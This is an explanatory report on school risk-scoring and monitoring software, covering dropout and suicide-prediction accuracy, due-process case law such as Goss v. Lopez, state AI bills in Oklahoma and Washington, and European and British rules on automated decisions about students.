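The Markup, an American newsroom that investigates technology, reported in 2023 that the system raised false alarms about Black and Hispanic students more often than about white students. This can be true even though the scores above made white students look worse than they were, because a false alarm rate also depends on how many students in each group get the label.

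Suppose 750 of the 1,000 students in one group will graduate on time, and 940 of the 1,000 in another. These rates match those of Black and white students, respectively, in Wisconsin in 2019–20. Suppose also that the high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, so that 30% of the students who receive it do not graduate on time. If the system labels 400 students in the first group, 280 of them will graduate on time anyway. If it labels 80 in the second, 56 will. The system will then have wrongly labelled 37% of the on-time graduates in the first group and 6% of those in the second.

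Which error does more harm depends on how the school responds to the risk label. If the school offers tutoring, a false alarm does little harm, and the students who lose out are those ranked too low to get the help they need. In Wisconsin these were non-white students, students with disabilities and students from low-income families, whom the system ranked behind equally at-risk classmates. If the label brings suspicion, as it did when deputies in Pasco County, Florida, received a list, the group with more false alarms is harmed more. A district that tests its system for bias therefore has to know how staff will use the scores, and a test that was adequate for tutoring is not enough to justify using the system for discipline.

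#### Whether the label helped

Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off, to test whether the label improved graduation. Wisconsin labelled a student high risk if the score plus its margin of error was below 78.5. A student whose total is 78.4 is almost identical to one whose total is 78.6, but only the first gets the label and priority for help. If students just below the cut-off graduate more often than those just above it, the label is the likely reason.

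The comparison covered 1,888 students within one point of that cut-off, in districts that logged in to the system at least once a year. The high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6), and moving from low to moderate risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect. If the effect of the high-risk label is real, it is large, about the same as moving from a school at the 35th percentile for graduation to one at the 85th. The comparison can't show how the label affected students with the very lowest scores, because it included only students near the cut-off.

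Earlier trials were no more encouraging. In one that Perdomo and colleagues describe, the US Department of Education randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in those schools, but suspensions and low grades had not changed.

One reason may be that nobody specified what schools should do once a student was labeled. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that Wisconsin gave schools no prescriptive guidance on acting on the scores and did not systematically record how they responded. The department did offer training and an action guide, but without systematic records it could not learn which responses worked.

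The individual scores may not have been necessary. Perdomo and colleagues calculated that the state could have directed help just as well using only facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and the income of the families they serve. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and the state could have given them extra money without labeling any child. The result depends on the sharp differences in wealth between Wisconsin's districts, and the researchers warn that it may not hold in a place like New York City.

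Wisconsin withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. In a letter to district administrators, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction called this a pause, during which it would explore tools that better met the needs of staff and students. On its website, the department still says that it is evaluating the system's future and advises districts to use their own data in the meantime. It also describes the score there as "a starting point for inquiry", and the evidence never supported using it for much more than that.

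### Predicting suicide

Suicide is much rarer than dropping out, and both false alarms and missed cases have worse consequences. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records, mostly from hospitals and insurers. In the studies that followed a whole group of patients over time, the models had a specificity of 93–95% but a sensitivity of about 46%, so they classed as low risk more than half of the people who later died by suicide or went to hospital for self-harm.

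The review summarised the models with a likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). This is how many times more likely a model is to flag someone who will come to harm than someone who won't. The invented district's software has a ratio of 27, while the real models averaged between 6.5 and 9.9. The next table shows what a ratio of 10 would achieve in four groups over one year.

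| Outcome and group | Base rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Hospital-treated self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 13% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 66% |

A school resembles the first two rows far more than the last two. With a ratio of 10, the invented district's positive predictive value would fall from 12% to about 5%. Spittal and colleagues conclude that such models are too inaccurate to screen for suicidal patients or to decide who gets treatment.

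Reviewers of research on young people have been more hopeful. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents*, combined 42 studies of about 1.4 million people aged 11 to 20 and found a sensitivity of 80% for suicide attempts. But only five of the studies had tested their models on data from elsewhere, where models usually do worse. Even when sensitivity is good, a large majority of alerts can be false, as the invented district shows.

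*Machine learning–based prediction of suicide attempts among adolescents* (So and Yeo, 2026) used anonymous survey answers from 448,798 ordinary South Korean school students, about 2.7% of whom reported a suicide attempt in the past year, and tested how well other answers identified them. At a threshold low enough to catch 70–75% of these students, only 10–11% of those flagged had reported an attempt. At a stricter threshold, 23–27% had, but the models caught only about 30% of the students who had reported one. Newer machine-learning methods hardly improved on logistic regression, a standard statistical technique that is decades old. The task was easier than the one schools face, because the attempts had already happened and the students had answered questions about hopelessness and stress that no school routinely has on file.

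*Association between plain-water consumption and suicide attempts among U.S. adolescents* supports the same conclusion with American survey data. Models that used only questions about behaviour had to flag between 39% and 57% of students to identify 80% of those who had reported a suicide attempt, and fewer than one in five of the flagged students had reported one. The models that did better included questions about suicidal thoughts and plans.

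That exception favours monitoring software, which can pick up a student's own words about suicide. None of these studies tested software that reads messages, and it might do better than models that work from hospital codes or survey answers. But it can't detect what a student never wrote. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026), a review of this research, reports that roughly 50 to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour do not disclose them, and that 11 to 17% of people who attempted suicide said they had no suicidal thoughts or plan beforehand. Disclosure is also a weak guide to who will die. In a study of more than 80,000 people over four years, those who reported suicidal thoughts nearly every day were ten times as likely to die by suicide as those who reported none, but 99.7% of those who reported them nearly every day did not die by suicide.

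Schools also have to judge whether a student is safe tonight, and suicide is harder to predict over short periods. Teismann and colleagues modelled suicide prediction among patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital, a group at very high risk. Over a year, a high-risk label produced about 77 false positives for each correct prediction. Over a single day it produced about 4,600, because so few people die by suicide on any one day. The daily figure is a rough estimate, but no plausible correction would make it small.

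Professional judgement does not solve this either. In a meta-analysis that Teismann and colleagues cite, clinicians had rated 70% of the patients who later harmed themselves as not at risk, and about 80% of those they rated as high risk did not harm themselves. The counsellor in the invented district, who is right about 90% of alerts, would be remarkably accurate if the job were to forecast suicide. A counsellor can more realistically find out what a message meant, whether the student is in distress now and what would help. Under England's clinical guideline on self-harm, clinicians should not sort patients into low, medium and high risk, either to predict suicide or to decide who receives treatment. A school product that places students in a "High Risk" or "Critical" category sorts them in very nearly the same way.

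### When a missed case may cost a life

This suggests that a risk score can justify an inquiry but seldom a restriction. A parent whose child has died might reasonably object that the school should have acted on a 12% chance, or even a 1% chance, because a student can recover from a wrongful suspension but not from death.

A low positive predictive value is no reason to ignore alerts. In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) argue that critics pay too much attention to positive predictive value and too little to what happens after the prediction. If the response is harmless and helps even those flagged wrongly, many false positives may be acceptable. They cite an economic study of American primary care, which found that a safety plan and follow-up phone calls would be worth their cost if as few as 0.8% of flagged patients went on to attempt suicide,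 or 0.07% to die by it. For a course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the thresholds were 1.7% and 0.2%.

A conversation with a counsellor would probably pass a similar test in most schools, although the study priced a medical service for a different population. A district that limits itself to conversations can also justify a lower threshold. Suppose the invented district lowers it until the software catches 45 of the 50 students in danger and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The district now misses five students instead of ten, but it has 1,040 alerts to look into. At half an hour each, they would take 520 hours of a counsellor's time, which many schools don't have, and tired staff may start to dismiss alerts unread. A district that worries about missing students in danger therefore also has a reason to hire counsellors.

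Restrictions need a much stronger justification because their harm grows with every false alert. If the district restricted all 339 students that its software first flagged, it would wrongly restrict seven to eight students for each one in danger. Most students in danger would not have died, and a restriction doesn't reliably protect those who would have, so the district could not justify that ratio by assuming that each correct restriction saves a life. Suspension may leave a suicidal student at home alone. An involuntary examination can keep a student safe for a few days, but the student and any friends who hear about it may also learn never to write such things.

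Restricting students on the alert alone should be compared with a prompt inquiry, since nobody proposes to ignore the alert. With the counsellor's check, the district restricts 66 students, 36 of whom are in danger. Without it, the district restricts four more students who are in danger and about 269 more who are not, or roughly 67 for each additional student in danger. Some districts might accept even that ratio if the restriction were an hour in a supervised room until a parent arrived, but it is very hard to defend for a police call or an involuntary examination. The district can also miss fewer students in danger by less drastic means, such as having the counsellor talk to a student again a few days after rejecting an alert.

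Changing how a school responds to alerts does not help the ten students whom the software never flagged. Teismann and colleagues warn that screening in schools can give staff a false sense of security, and they see advantages in prevention programmes for all students. A school that is reassured by the absence of an alert may miss students whom a teacher would otherwise have asked about.

A school sometimes has to act at once, and it can do so without claiming to predict anything. Teismann and colleagues describe a precautionary principle under which the severity of a plausible threat can justify action even when nobody can reliably estimate its probability. Doctors treat chest pain this way. If a student writes that they will take a named drug tonight and already have it, staff should make sure that someone is with them, whether the software's confidence was 12% or 90%. The student's words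 and situation, which a person has read, justify this response. The score only brought them to someone's attention. The principle has limits. Most people with severe suicidal thoughts do not die in the near term, so Teismann and colleagues think that hospitalizing someone involuntarily because of severity alone raises much the same ethical problem as doing so because of a risk score.

This reasoning only works if there is something for a person to read. When a student's wellness level in Securly reaches Critical, staff have to open the messages behind it before they can claim to know of any danger. A list like Wisconsin's or Pasco County's contains no messages. A counsellor can use it to decide whom to ask about school, but it can't show that a student must be kept out of a classroom today.

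## What the law requires before a student is restricted

The law rarely sets a minimum accuracy for alerts. In the United States, it mainly regulates what a public school does before removing a student, whatever prompted the removal. The school must usually hear the student's side first, but no general federal rule requires it to consult a counsellor. Federal law gives parents a formal role mainly when the student has a disability. European law regulates the automation itself and restricts important decisions that software makes without human involvement. Both approaches leave some restrictions uncovered, including some of the most severe.

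### Notice, evidence and a chance to answer

The basic American rule comes from Goss v. Lopez, a 1975 Supreme Court decision. Nine students sued after public schools in Columbus, Ohio, suspended them for 10 days without a hearing during unrest and racial demonstrations in 1971. Ohio law required only that the school notify the parents within 24 hours and give its reasons. The Court held, five to four, that this was not enough.

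*Goss v. Lopez to Today* (Swem, 2017) explains the Supreme Court's reasoning. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking away a person's liberty or property without due process of law, which means a fair procedure. Ohio had promised its children a public education, and the Court treated that promise as a form of property. It also treated a student's reputation, which a suspension on the record can damage, as a form of liberty.

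Before suspending a student for 10 days or less, a public school must tell the student, orally or in writing, what they are accused of. If the student denies it, the school must explain its evidence and let the student give their side. A principal can do all of this in one conversation, minutes after the incident. The Court did not require schools to allow lawyers, witnesses or cross-examination for short suspensions, because it thought even abbreviated trials might overwhelm schools. Ohio's law had required only notification, and the Court added a brief consultation with the student, but not with parents or a counsellor.

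After an alert, the principal would have to tell the student what the software flagged and ask about it. Showing the student the flagged message would normally be enough to explain the evidence. A bare risk score probably would not, because a number or a "Critical" label doesn't identify anything the student did. The Court was not considering software, but its concern that school officials often act "on the reports and advice of others" also applies to a vendor's alert.

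Goss also has an emergency exception that lets a school remove a student immediately if their presence poses a continuing danger to people or property, or an ongoing threat of disrupting teaching. The school must then hold the conversation as soon as is practical. An ongoing threat of disruption is enough, even without a risk of imminent serious harm. But an alert that is probably wrong is weak evidence that the student poses a danger or a threat of disruption.

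The Marana case may test this rule. The family alleges that the principal suspended their son without speaking to him, yet the school let him onto campus for a practice exam. If both are true, the district will struggle to argue that he was too dangerous to be heard before the suspension. It could instead argue that the principal had already heard his mother's explanation.

A 2025 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Arizona, bears on that argument. The Goldwater Institute's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the case, K.J. v. Jackson. After a fight, a student gave his account and received a three-day suspension. An administrator later watched surveillance video, decided that the student had not acted in self-defence, and phoned the student's mother to say that the school was extending the suspension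 and recommending expulsion. Nobody explained the new evidence to either of them or asked the student about it, and he missed 16 days of school. The court held that the student's first conversation with the school did not cover the new evidence.

The Marana principal did tell the mother about the message, so the cases differ. K.J. is more directly relevant to a school that keeps receiving alerts. If a principal discusses one message with a student and the vendor then sends five more, the principal should discuss those with the student too before using them to lengthen the suspension.

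In *Goss*, the Supreme Court did not decide what a school must do before expelling a student or suspending one for more than 10 days, saying only that these punishments may require more formal procedures. According to the Gillis Long Desk Manual's *Constitutional Requirements*, a guide for lawyers, courts have typically required more protection for more severe punishments, including an impartial decision-maker when a school seeks expulsion. Courts have not agreed on a single list of required protections.

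The Goldwater Institute's brief comes from a dispute over that list. A Missouri district suspended a 12-year-old girl for a school year over a social media threat that she said she had seen in someone else's Snapchat story. Her lawyers say the superintendent conceded that he had no evidence she was lying, and later objected that she should have told an adult rather than someone she had met online. They want the court to require protections including clear written charges, time to prepare and a chance to question witnesses. This is one side's account, but it shows that families may still have to argue over many basic procedures 50 years after Goss.

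Winning in court may not help the student much. Shuchman (2025), in *A Needed Gloss to Goss*, reviews research on these lawsuits and finds that students seldom win, and that those who do usually get only a new hearing. Students facing long suspensions or expulsion typically stay out of school during the early stages of an appeal, so those who win may already have missed that time in school. Goss applies only to schools that count as part of the state. Private schools generally do not, and courts disagree about charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run.

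State law can require more than the Constitution does, and some states also require schools to tell parents. But a school's own rules may omit a right that state law grants. Shuchman cites a 2015 review of 164 charter school discipline policies in New York, 133 of which did not mention a right to written notice of a suspension, although state law requires that notice.

### Weighing an alert under Mathews v. Eldridge

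The year after Goss, the Supreme Court adopted a general test for how much procedure a person is due before the government takes something from them. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which concerned disability benefits, the Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk;
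- the government's own interest, including the cost and trouble of the safeguard.

Shuchman points out that the Court has never applied this test to school discipline. But lawyers for students rely on it, and it is useful for deciding what should happen between an alert and a restriction.

The private interest at stake depends on the restriction. A student who can't use an email account for an afternoon loses little, but a suspended student misses teaching. Shuchman argues that suspension is a larger loss than it was in 1975 because schools now provide so much else. In 2019–20, more than half of American public school students received free or reduced-price meals at school, and most states require schools to offer some health care. Arrest and involuntary examination take away a student's physical freedom.

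A counsellor's check can reduce the risk of error. In the invented district, it cut false alerts from 299 to 30. If the district suspended every student whose alert stood, the check would prevent 269 wrongful suspensions. At half an hour per alert, checking all 339 would take about 170 hours, or only 38 minutes for each wrongful suspension avoided. The government's interest in safety weighs against the check, because the counsellor would also dismiss alerts about four students in danger, though follow-up conversations can reduce that risk.

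The result changes if the school accuses the student of writing a threat rather than of being dangerous. An alert is poor evidence that a student is dangerous, but it is often excellent evidence that the student typed certain words. If the school's rule forbids any written threat, joking or not, the principal can be almost certain from a screenshot that the student broke it. The risk of error then appears small, and a court may see little value in consulting anyone about whether the student meant it. Marana's warning that jokes could lead to long suspensions or expulsion had this effect. A school that wants consultation to matter therefore has to make intent or danger part of what it decides.

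Mathews also bears on when a hearing must take place. The Court allowed the government to stop disability payments before holding a full hearing. Six years earlier, in Goldberg v. Kelly, it had required a hearing before the government stopped welfare payments, which people depended on for basic needs. A school can similarly restrict a student before hearing from them if waiting would be dangerous. It gains little by doing so if the alert concerns an essay written last week or the student is sitting safely in the principal's office.

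### When the student has a disability

Students who qualify for special education have a further protection called a manifestation determination. The federal rules in eCFR's *Authority of school personnel* require one when a district decides to change such a student's placement because of misconduct. A removal of more than 10 school days in a row always counts as a change of placement. Shorter removals can count together if they total more than 10 school days in a school year, follow similar behaviour and form a pattern based on factors such as their length and how close together they were.

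The district must tell the parents on the day it decides. Within 10 school days, it must meet with the parents and relevant members of the team that plans the student's special education. They review the student's file, teachers' observations and anything relevant that the parents provide. They then decide whether the disability caused the conduct or had a direct and substantial relationship to it, and whether the conduct resulted directly from the district's failure to deliver the support it had promised.

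If the answer to either question is yes, the school must normally return the student to the previous placement, unless the parents and the district agree on a different one. It must also assess the causes of the behaviour and write or revise a plan to address it. If both answers are no, the school may discipline the student like any other student but must keep providing educational services.

Suppose monitoring software flags an autistic student for pasting a violent line from a video game into a chat, and the school suspends the student for 15 days. The review would have to consider whether the student's disability explains the message. The parents would take part in that judgement, so they would be consulted much more fully than Goss requires. But the review comes after the decision to remove the student, who may already be at home by then. If the suspension lasted exactly 10 days and was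 the first that year, the school would not have to hold a review. Repeated alerts can still lead to one, since two six-day suspensions for similar messages total 12 days and may form a pattern.

A school may move a student to another setting for up to 45 school days, even if the disability caused the behaviour, but only if the student had a weapon, was involved with illegal drugs or seriously injured someone at school or a school event. Typing a message about a gun meets none of these conditions, so a written threat does not by itself allow the school to make this move. If the district believes the student's return is substantially likely to lead to injury, it can instead ask a hearing officer to order a move of up to 45 school days. The hearing must take place within 20 school days, and the decision must follow within another 10.

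Students who have not yet qualified for special education are also protected if the district already had reason to know of a disability. Under the rules, a district has reason to know if a parent expressed concern in writing, a parent requested an evaluation, or staff raised specific concerns about a pattern of behaviour directly with a supervisor. This list does not include automated alerts, so a district could apparently receive two years of alerts about a student's distress and still say it did not know of a disability, unless an employee had read them and raised the pattern with a supervisor.

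### Restrictions that trigger none of these rules

Both Goss and the disability review apply only when a student is removed from school or from a placement. In many responses to an alert, the student is not removed, or is removed by someone other than the school.

| Restriction | Does Goss require a hearing? | Does the disability review apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file or locking an account | Probably not | No |
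| Searching a bag | No | No |
| Barring a student from a team or club | Usually not | Usually not |
| Putting a student on a risk list | Probably not | No |
| Suspension of 10 days or less | Yes | Only as part of a pattern totalling more than 10 days |
| Longer suspension or expulsion for misconduct | Yes, and usually more | Yes |
| Calling the police | No | No |
| Involuntary hospital examination | No; state mental health law governs it | No |

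A locked account is a mild example of the problem. The student can still attend class, so the lock is not a suspension. Shuchman notes that courts have not treated sports and other extracurricular activities as property under the Constitution, and a school email account probably doesn't qualify either. The answer might change if the lock lasted for weeks and the student could not do assignments without the account, because the school would then be withholding part of the student's education. A court might also treat a student's own photographs as property.

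Other constitutional rights may apply where due process does not. According to the law firm AALRR, the students suing the Lawrence school district rely on the First Amendment, which protects speech, and the Fourth, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The students say Gaggle deleted drafts of student journalism as well as photographs. The Fourth Amendment also limits bag searches. Under New Jersey v. T.L.O., a 1985 Supreme Court decision, school staff need reasonable grounds to suspect that a search will turn up evidence of wrongdoing. That standard is lower than the one police must normally meet, and it does not require staff to ask the student or a parent first.

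A risk list can be hard to challenge, even though Goss recognised an interest in reputation. In Paul v. Davis (1976), the police had given shopkeepers a flyer naming a man as an active shoplifter. The Supreme Court held that damage to reputation alone was not enough to require due process. A student on a list like Pasco County's would therefore have to show that the label also took away something the law protects, such as a place in school.

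For the most severe restrictions, such as arrest or involuntary examination, the school hands the decision to someone else. Goss requires a school to talk to a student before a one-day suspension, but not before calling the police, who could hold the student overnight. The police must meet their own legal standards before an arrest, and state law sets the conditions for an involuntary examination. Neither set of rules guarantees the school's counsellor a say. The disability rules expressly allow schools to report crimes, but a school that reports a crime by a student with a disability must also send the authorities the student's special education and disciplinary records to consider, as far as privacy law permits.

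### "Primary basis" and "determinative basis"

State legislatures have begun to limit automated decisions directly. Bellwether's *Structural Signals* (2026) counted about 60 bills on artificial intelligence and the modernisation of school systems that passed at least one state legislative chamber in 2026. Bills from Oklahoma and Washington show that a few words can greatly change a bill's effect.

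#### Oklahoma's act

The *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (Senate Bill 1734) took effect on 1 July 2026. It forbids schools to use artificial intelligence tools as the "primary basis" for grading, discipline, placement, promotion, retention or "other high-stakes educational decisions". School employees must remain responsible for decisions that AI informs and may not delegate them to a system or a vendor. The act also requires each district to adopt an AI policy before the 2027–28 school year, but the state education department's guidance treats the "primary basis" ban as already in force.

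The act does not define "primary basis". In ordinary English the phrase means the main reason, so a principal may not suspend a student mainly because the software gave a high score. But the principal may use the score as one of several reasons, as long as another reason weighs more. The principal may also read the message that triggered an alert and suspend the student for writing it. The main reason would then be the student's words, even though nobody would have seen them without the software. The act does not require the principal to ask the student, the parents or a counsellor what the words meant.

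The State of Oklahoma's *Guidance and Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence in Oklahoma K-12 Schools* (2026) interprets the ban as a rule about who decides. It says a qualified human must always make the final determination, and suggests that districts ask vendors whether a tool can be set to require an educator's review and manual confirmation before any disciplinary outcome. Such a setting is useful but demands less than the statute, because an assistant principal could make every final determination by clicking "confirm" on each recommendation, and the software would still be the primary basis for the decisions.

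It is less clear whether the act covers safety monitoring, because most of it concerns teaching. The legislature's findings discuss classroom technology, and the duties to put a teacher in charge and review AI outputs apply to "classroom AI tools" or tools designed for students to use. Gaggle and Omnilert don't fit either description well. Parents can opt their children out only of student-facing tools, so they probably can't use the act to refuse monitoring.

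The ban on using AI as the primary basis for a decision covers "artificial intelligence tools", without the word "classroom", and appears in a list of conditions that apply whenever a district uses AI. The legislature used the narrower term in the two paragraphs just before it, which suggests that it chose the broader one deliberately. The broader reading also fits another provision, which requires districts to disclose all AI tools every year. The ban could still be narrower, since the disclosure must include each tool's educational purpose and the ban's final phrase mentions educational decisions.

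Whether the ban applies probably depends on the decision a school makes rather than the tool it uses. If a school suspends a student because of a monitoring alert, it is making a disciplinary decision, which the act names, so the software must not be the primary basis. Calling the police or asking for a mental health examination is harder to describe as an educational decision. Locking a student's account falls somewhere between these cases. The act sets no penalty for breaking the rule and gives families no express right to sue, so an authoritative answer may take years.

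Oklahoma's definition of AI may also exclude some tools. It comes from a federal statute that describes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. A machine-learning model plainly qualifies, but a vendor could argue that a simple list of forbidden words does not, even though a false alert from either can do a student the same harm.

#### Washington's bill

The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5956* (2026) was more specific about safety and discipline. It covered "automated decision systems", meaning any computational process that makes or materially influences decisions or recommendations about a student. That definition would have included a keyword list. Such a system could not be the "sole or determinative basis" for a disciplinary decision.

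A determinative basis is a reason that decides the outcome, even if other reasons carry more weight. Suppose a student has three earlier incidents on record, and the principal is undecided between a warning and a suspension but chooses suspension because of a high risk score. The earlier incidents may still be the primary basis, so Oklahoma's wording would probably permit the suspension. But the score was determinative, since without it the student would have received a warning. Washington's wording is stricter here, though it would be hard to enforce unless the principal recorded how the score affected the decision.

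The bill also barred schools from suspending, expelling or removing a student, assigning them to an alternative setting or referring them to the police based on a score alone. Schools also could not do these things based on surveillance data alone, without "independent human investigation and consideration of context". By including police referrals, the bill addressed a gap left by Goss. But it did not apply its stricter word, "determinative", to those referrals, so this provision alone would not have stopped a school from calling the police because of a score and one other minor fact.

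It gave little protection to a student whose account the software locked, because its definition of discipline covered suspension, exclusion from class, activities or transport, and assignment to an alternative setting, but not the loss of files or an account.

The table compares how the two texts would probably treat five situations.

| Situation | Oklahoma's act | Washington's bill |
|---|---|---|
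| A principal suspends a student because of a score, without reading the messages behind it | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A principal reads the flagged message and suspends without asking the student about it | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| Earlier incidents weigh most, but a score tips the decision towards suspension | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden |
| A school refers a student to the police on a score alone | Probably not covered | Forbidden |
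| Software locks a student's account | Unclear | Not covered |

How the bill handled the second situation depended on what counted as an investigation. A House committee tried to define the term in an amendment, the Washington State Legislature's *SSB 5956* (2026). Under its definition, an authorised employee or contractor would review the surveillance data in good faith, assess its accuracy and reliability, and document the result. A vendor's reviewer who had never met the student might have qualified as a contractor. The amendment's summary described a better definition, under which the reviewer would also exercise independent judgement and need not defer to the software, but the operative text omitted this. Neither version mentioned talking to the student, a parent or a counsellor.

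The bill was similarly uneven on risk scores. It barred schools from using software as the sole or determinative basis for scoring an individual student's likelihood of misconduct, crime, gang affiliation or violence, and from keeping watchlists based wholly on software. It did not mention scores for the risk of suicide or dropping out. It expressly allowed schools to use software to set a "level of concern" for planning supportive help. This fits fairly well with the evidence on what a score can justify.

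The bill would have let schools disclose monitoring data to the police only if the law required it, or if serious physical harm was imminent on school grounds or at a school event. Read literally, it would have stopped a school from passing on an alert about a student writing about suicide at home at night so that the police could do a wellness check, even if no parent answered the phone, unless another law required the disclosure.

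Washington did not adopt the bill. The Senate passed it 35 to 13 on 10 February 2026, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SSB 5956* (2026). The House Education Committee then approved an amended version, with ten members in favor, six opposed and two making no recommendation, according to the legislature's *House Bill Report SSB 5956* (2026). Nobody testified against it there, although the Security Industry Association objected to its strict limits on facial recognition. The legislature marked the committee's amendment "not considered" on 12 March and returned the bill to the Senate Rules Committee. BillTrack50's *WA SB5956* (2026) lists it as dead.

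An earlier Washington law requires school districts to have a process for multidisciplinary threat assessment. According to the House report, this process must prohibit suspending or expelling a student solely because of the assessment. The state has no equivalent rule for automated scores, though it would be odd for a school to give a score more weight than the judgement of its own trained team.

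### European law on automated decisions

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both public and private schools. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A suspension would almost certainly meet that standard. A brief account lock probably would not, but one that kept a student out of an exam might.

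Under the article's three exceptions, an organisation may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A state school would usually need a law, because families can't freely refuse consent to a system on which their child's schooling depends. If the school relied on a contract or consent, it would have to let the student obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as the health information in many self-harm alerts, face tighter limits.

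On automated decisions, the GDPR mentions children specifically only in its introductory recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves. Recital 71 says that such decisions should not concern a child. In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities concluded that this is not an absolute ban. They advised organisations not to rely, as a rule, on the exceptions to justify automated decisions about children, but accepted that this may sometimes be necessary, for example to protect a child's welfare. A school could cite that example if its software blocked a website about suicide methods at midnight. The example would be much less persuasive for a suspension, because a suspension can wait until a person has looked at the case.

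Under the same guidelines, a decision is still "solely" automated if an employee routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result. A school therefore cannot avoid the article just by having an employee approve each result. The human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

#### When a score is itself the decision

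The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA. When she asked the company to explain the score, it told her what the score was and outlined its method in general terms, but kept the details secret. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced information and that the bank had made the decision.

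The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The Court reasoned that people would otherwise have no effective protection, because the lender would be responsible for the decision instead of the company that knew how the score worked, and the lender would be unable to explain the score.

Monitoring vendors and schools can divide responsibility in the same way. Suppose a vendor labels students "Critical" and a school removes nearly every student who receives the label. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the vendor's label could itself count as the decision, even though a deputy head signs each removal. If staff open the messages, speak to the students and reject most of the labels, the school is not drawing strongly on them. The case concerned loans, and the Court set no percentage at which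 reliance becomes strong. A school defending itself would need records of how often its staff rejected the vendor's labels, because a policy promising human review would not show whether the review changed anything.

Article 22 of the GDPR does not require the school to consult a counsellor or parent in advance. If a competent member of staff reviews the case, even alone, the article may not apply. The student then keeps other GDPR rights, including the right to see their personal data, but not the specific right to contest an automated decision.

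### British rules since the 2025 act

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it. In judging this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. A principal who approves a risk score without examining the basis for it would struggle to show meaningful involvement under this test too. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it.

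The act relaxes the rule for ordinary personal data. An organisation may generally make significant decisions by software alone, but it must give people information about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards can operate after the decision has taken effect, so a student could lose something important before speaking to a person, which is closer to an appeal than to consultation.

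Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including information about health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. A significant decision based even partly on such data may be fully automated only with explicit consent, or where a contract or the law supports it and there is also a substantial public interest with a basis in law. A school's scoring system that uses attendance and grades may fall under the relaxed rule, but one that acts on messages about depression or self-harm will usually fall under the strict one.

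#### Who may exclude a pupil in England

In English state schools, the law allows only the head teacher, or someone formally acting as head, to suspend a pupil or exclude them permanently. Software and vendors cannot make that decision, and a safeguarding lead who thinks a pupil is dangerous can only advise the head. Under the government's statutory guidance, in keeping with the UN child rights convention, the head should also take the pupil's views into account before deciding, unless this would be inappropriate.

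The head may exclude a pupil only on disciplinary grounds, and must decide what happened on the balance of probabilities, that is, what is more likely than not to have happened. The head therefore has no power to suspend a pupil for being rated high-risk by software if the pupil has broken no rule. If an alert contains a threat, the head must find that the pupil probably wrote it and that writing it deserved the punishment. For a permanent exclusion, the pupil must have committed a serious breach or persistent breaches of the behaviour policy, and letting the pupil stay must be likely to seriously harm the education or welfare of the pupil or others.

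Schools can't avoid these rules by calling a suspension something else. The guidance treats sending a pupil home to "cool off" without the formal process as unlawful, even if the parents agree. Telling a pupil to stay away until someone has looked into an alert would probably be unlawful for the same reason. But the rule about the head covers only exclusion, so other staff may take a pupil out of a lesson, confiscate a phone or lock an account under the school's behaviour policy.

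### What the EU AI Act covers and omits

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their intended use, banning some uses and classing others as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it, and a school using it must assign that task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to trust its output automatically, and disregard or override that output. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties for education uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

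The Act lists four high-risk uses in education. They cover systems intended to decide admission or assign students to institutions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess the level of education a person should receive, and detect forbidden behaviour during tests. The list was written for grading and selection, so it includes exam supervision but omits most software meant to detect danger.

| School system | Position under the AI Act |
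|---|---|
| Software that watches for cheating in exams | High-risk |
| Software that decides admissions or evaluates learning outcomes | High-risk |
| Dropout or failure prediction | Not named; high-risk if its intended use fits one of the four entries |
| Scanning messages for threats or self-harm | Not on the education list |
| Detecting guns on camera | Not on the education list; may be high-risk if it dispatches emergency services |
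| Identifying students at a distance by their faces | High-risk under the separate entry on biometrics, where other law permits it |
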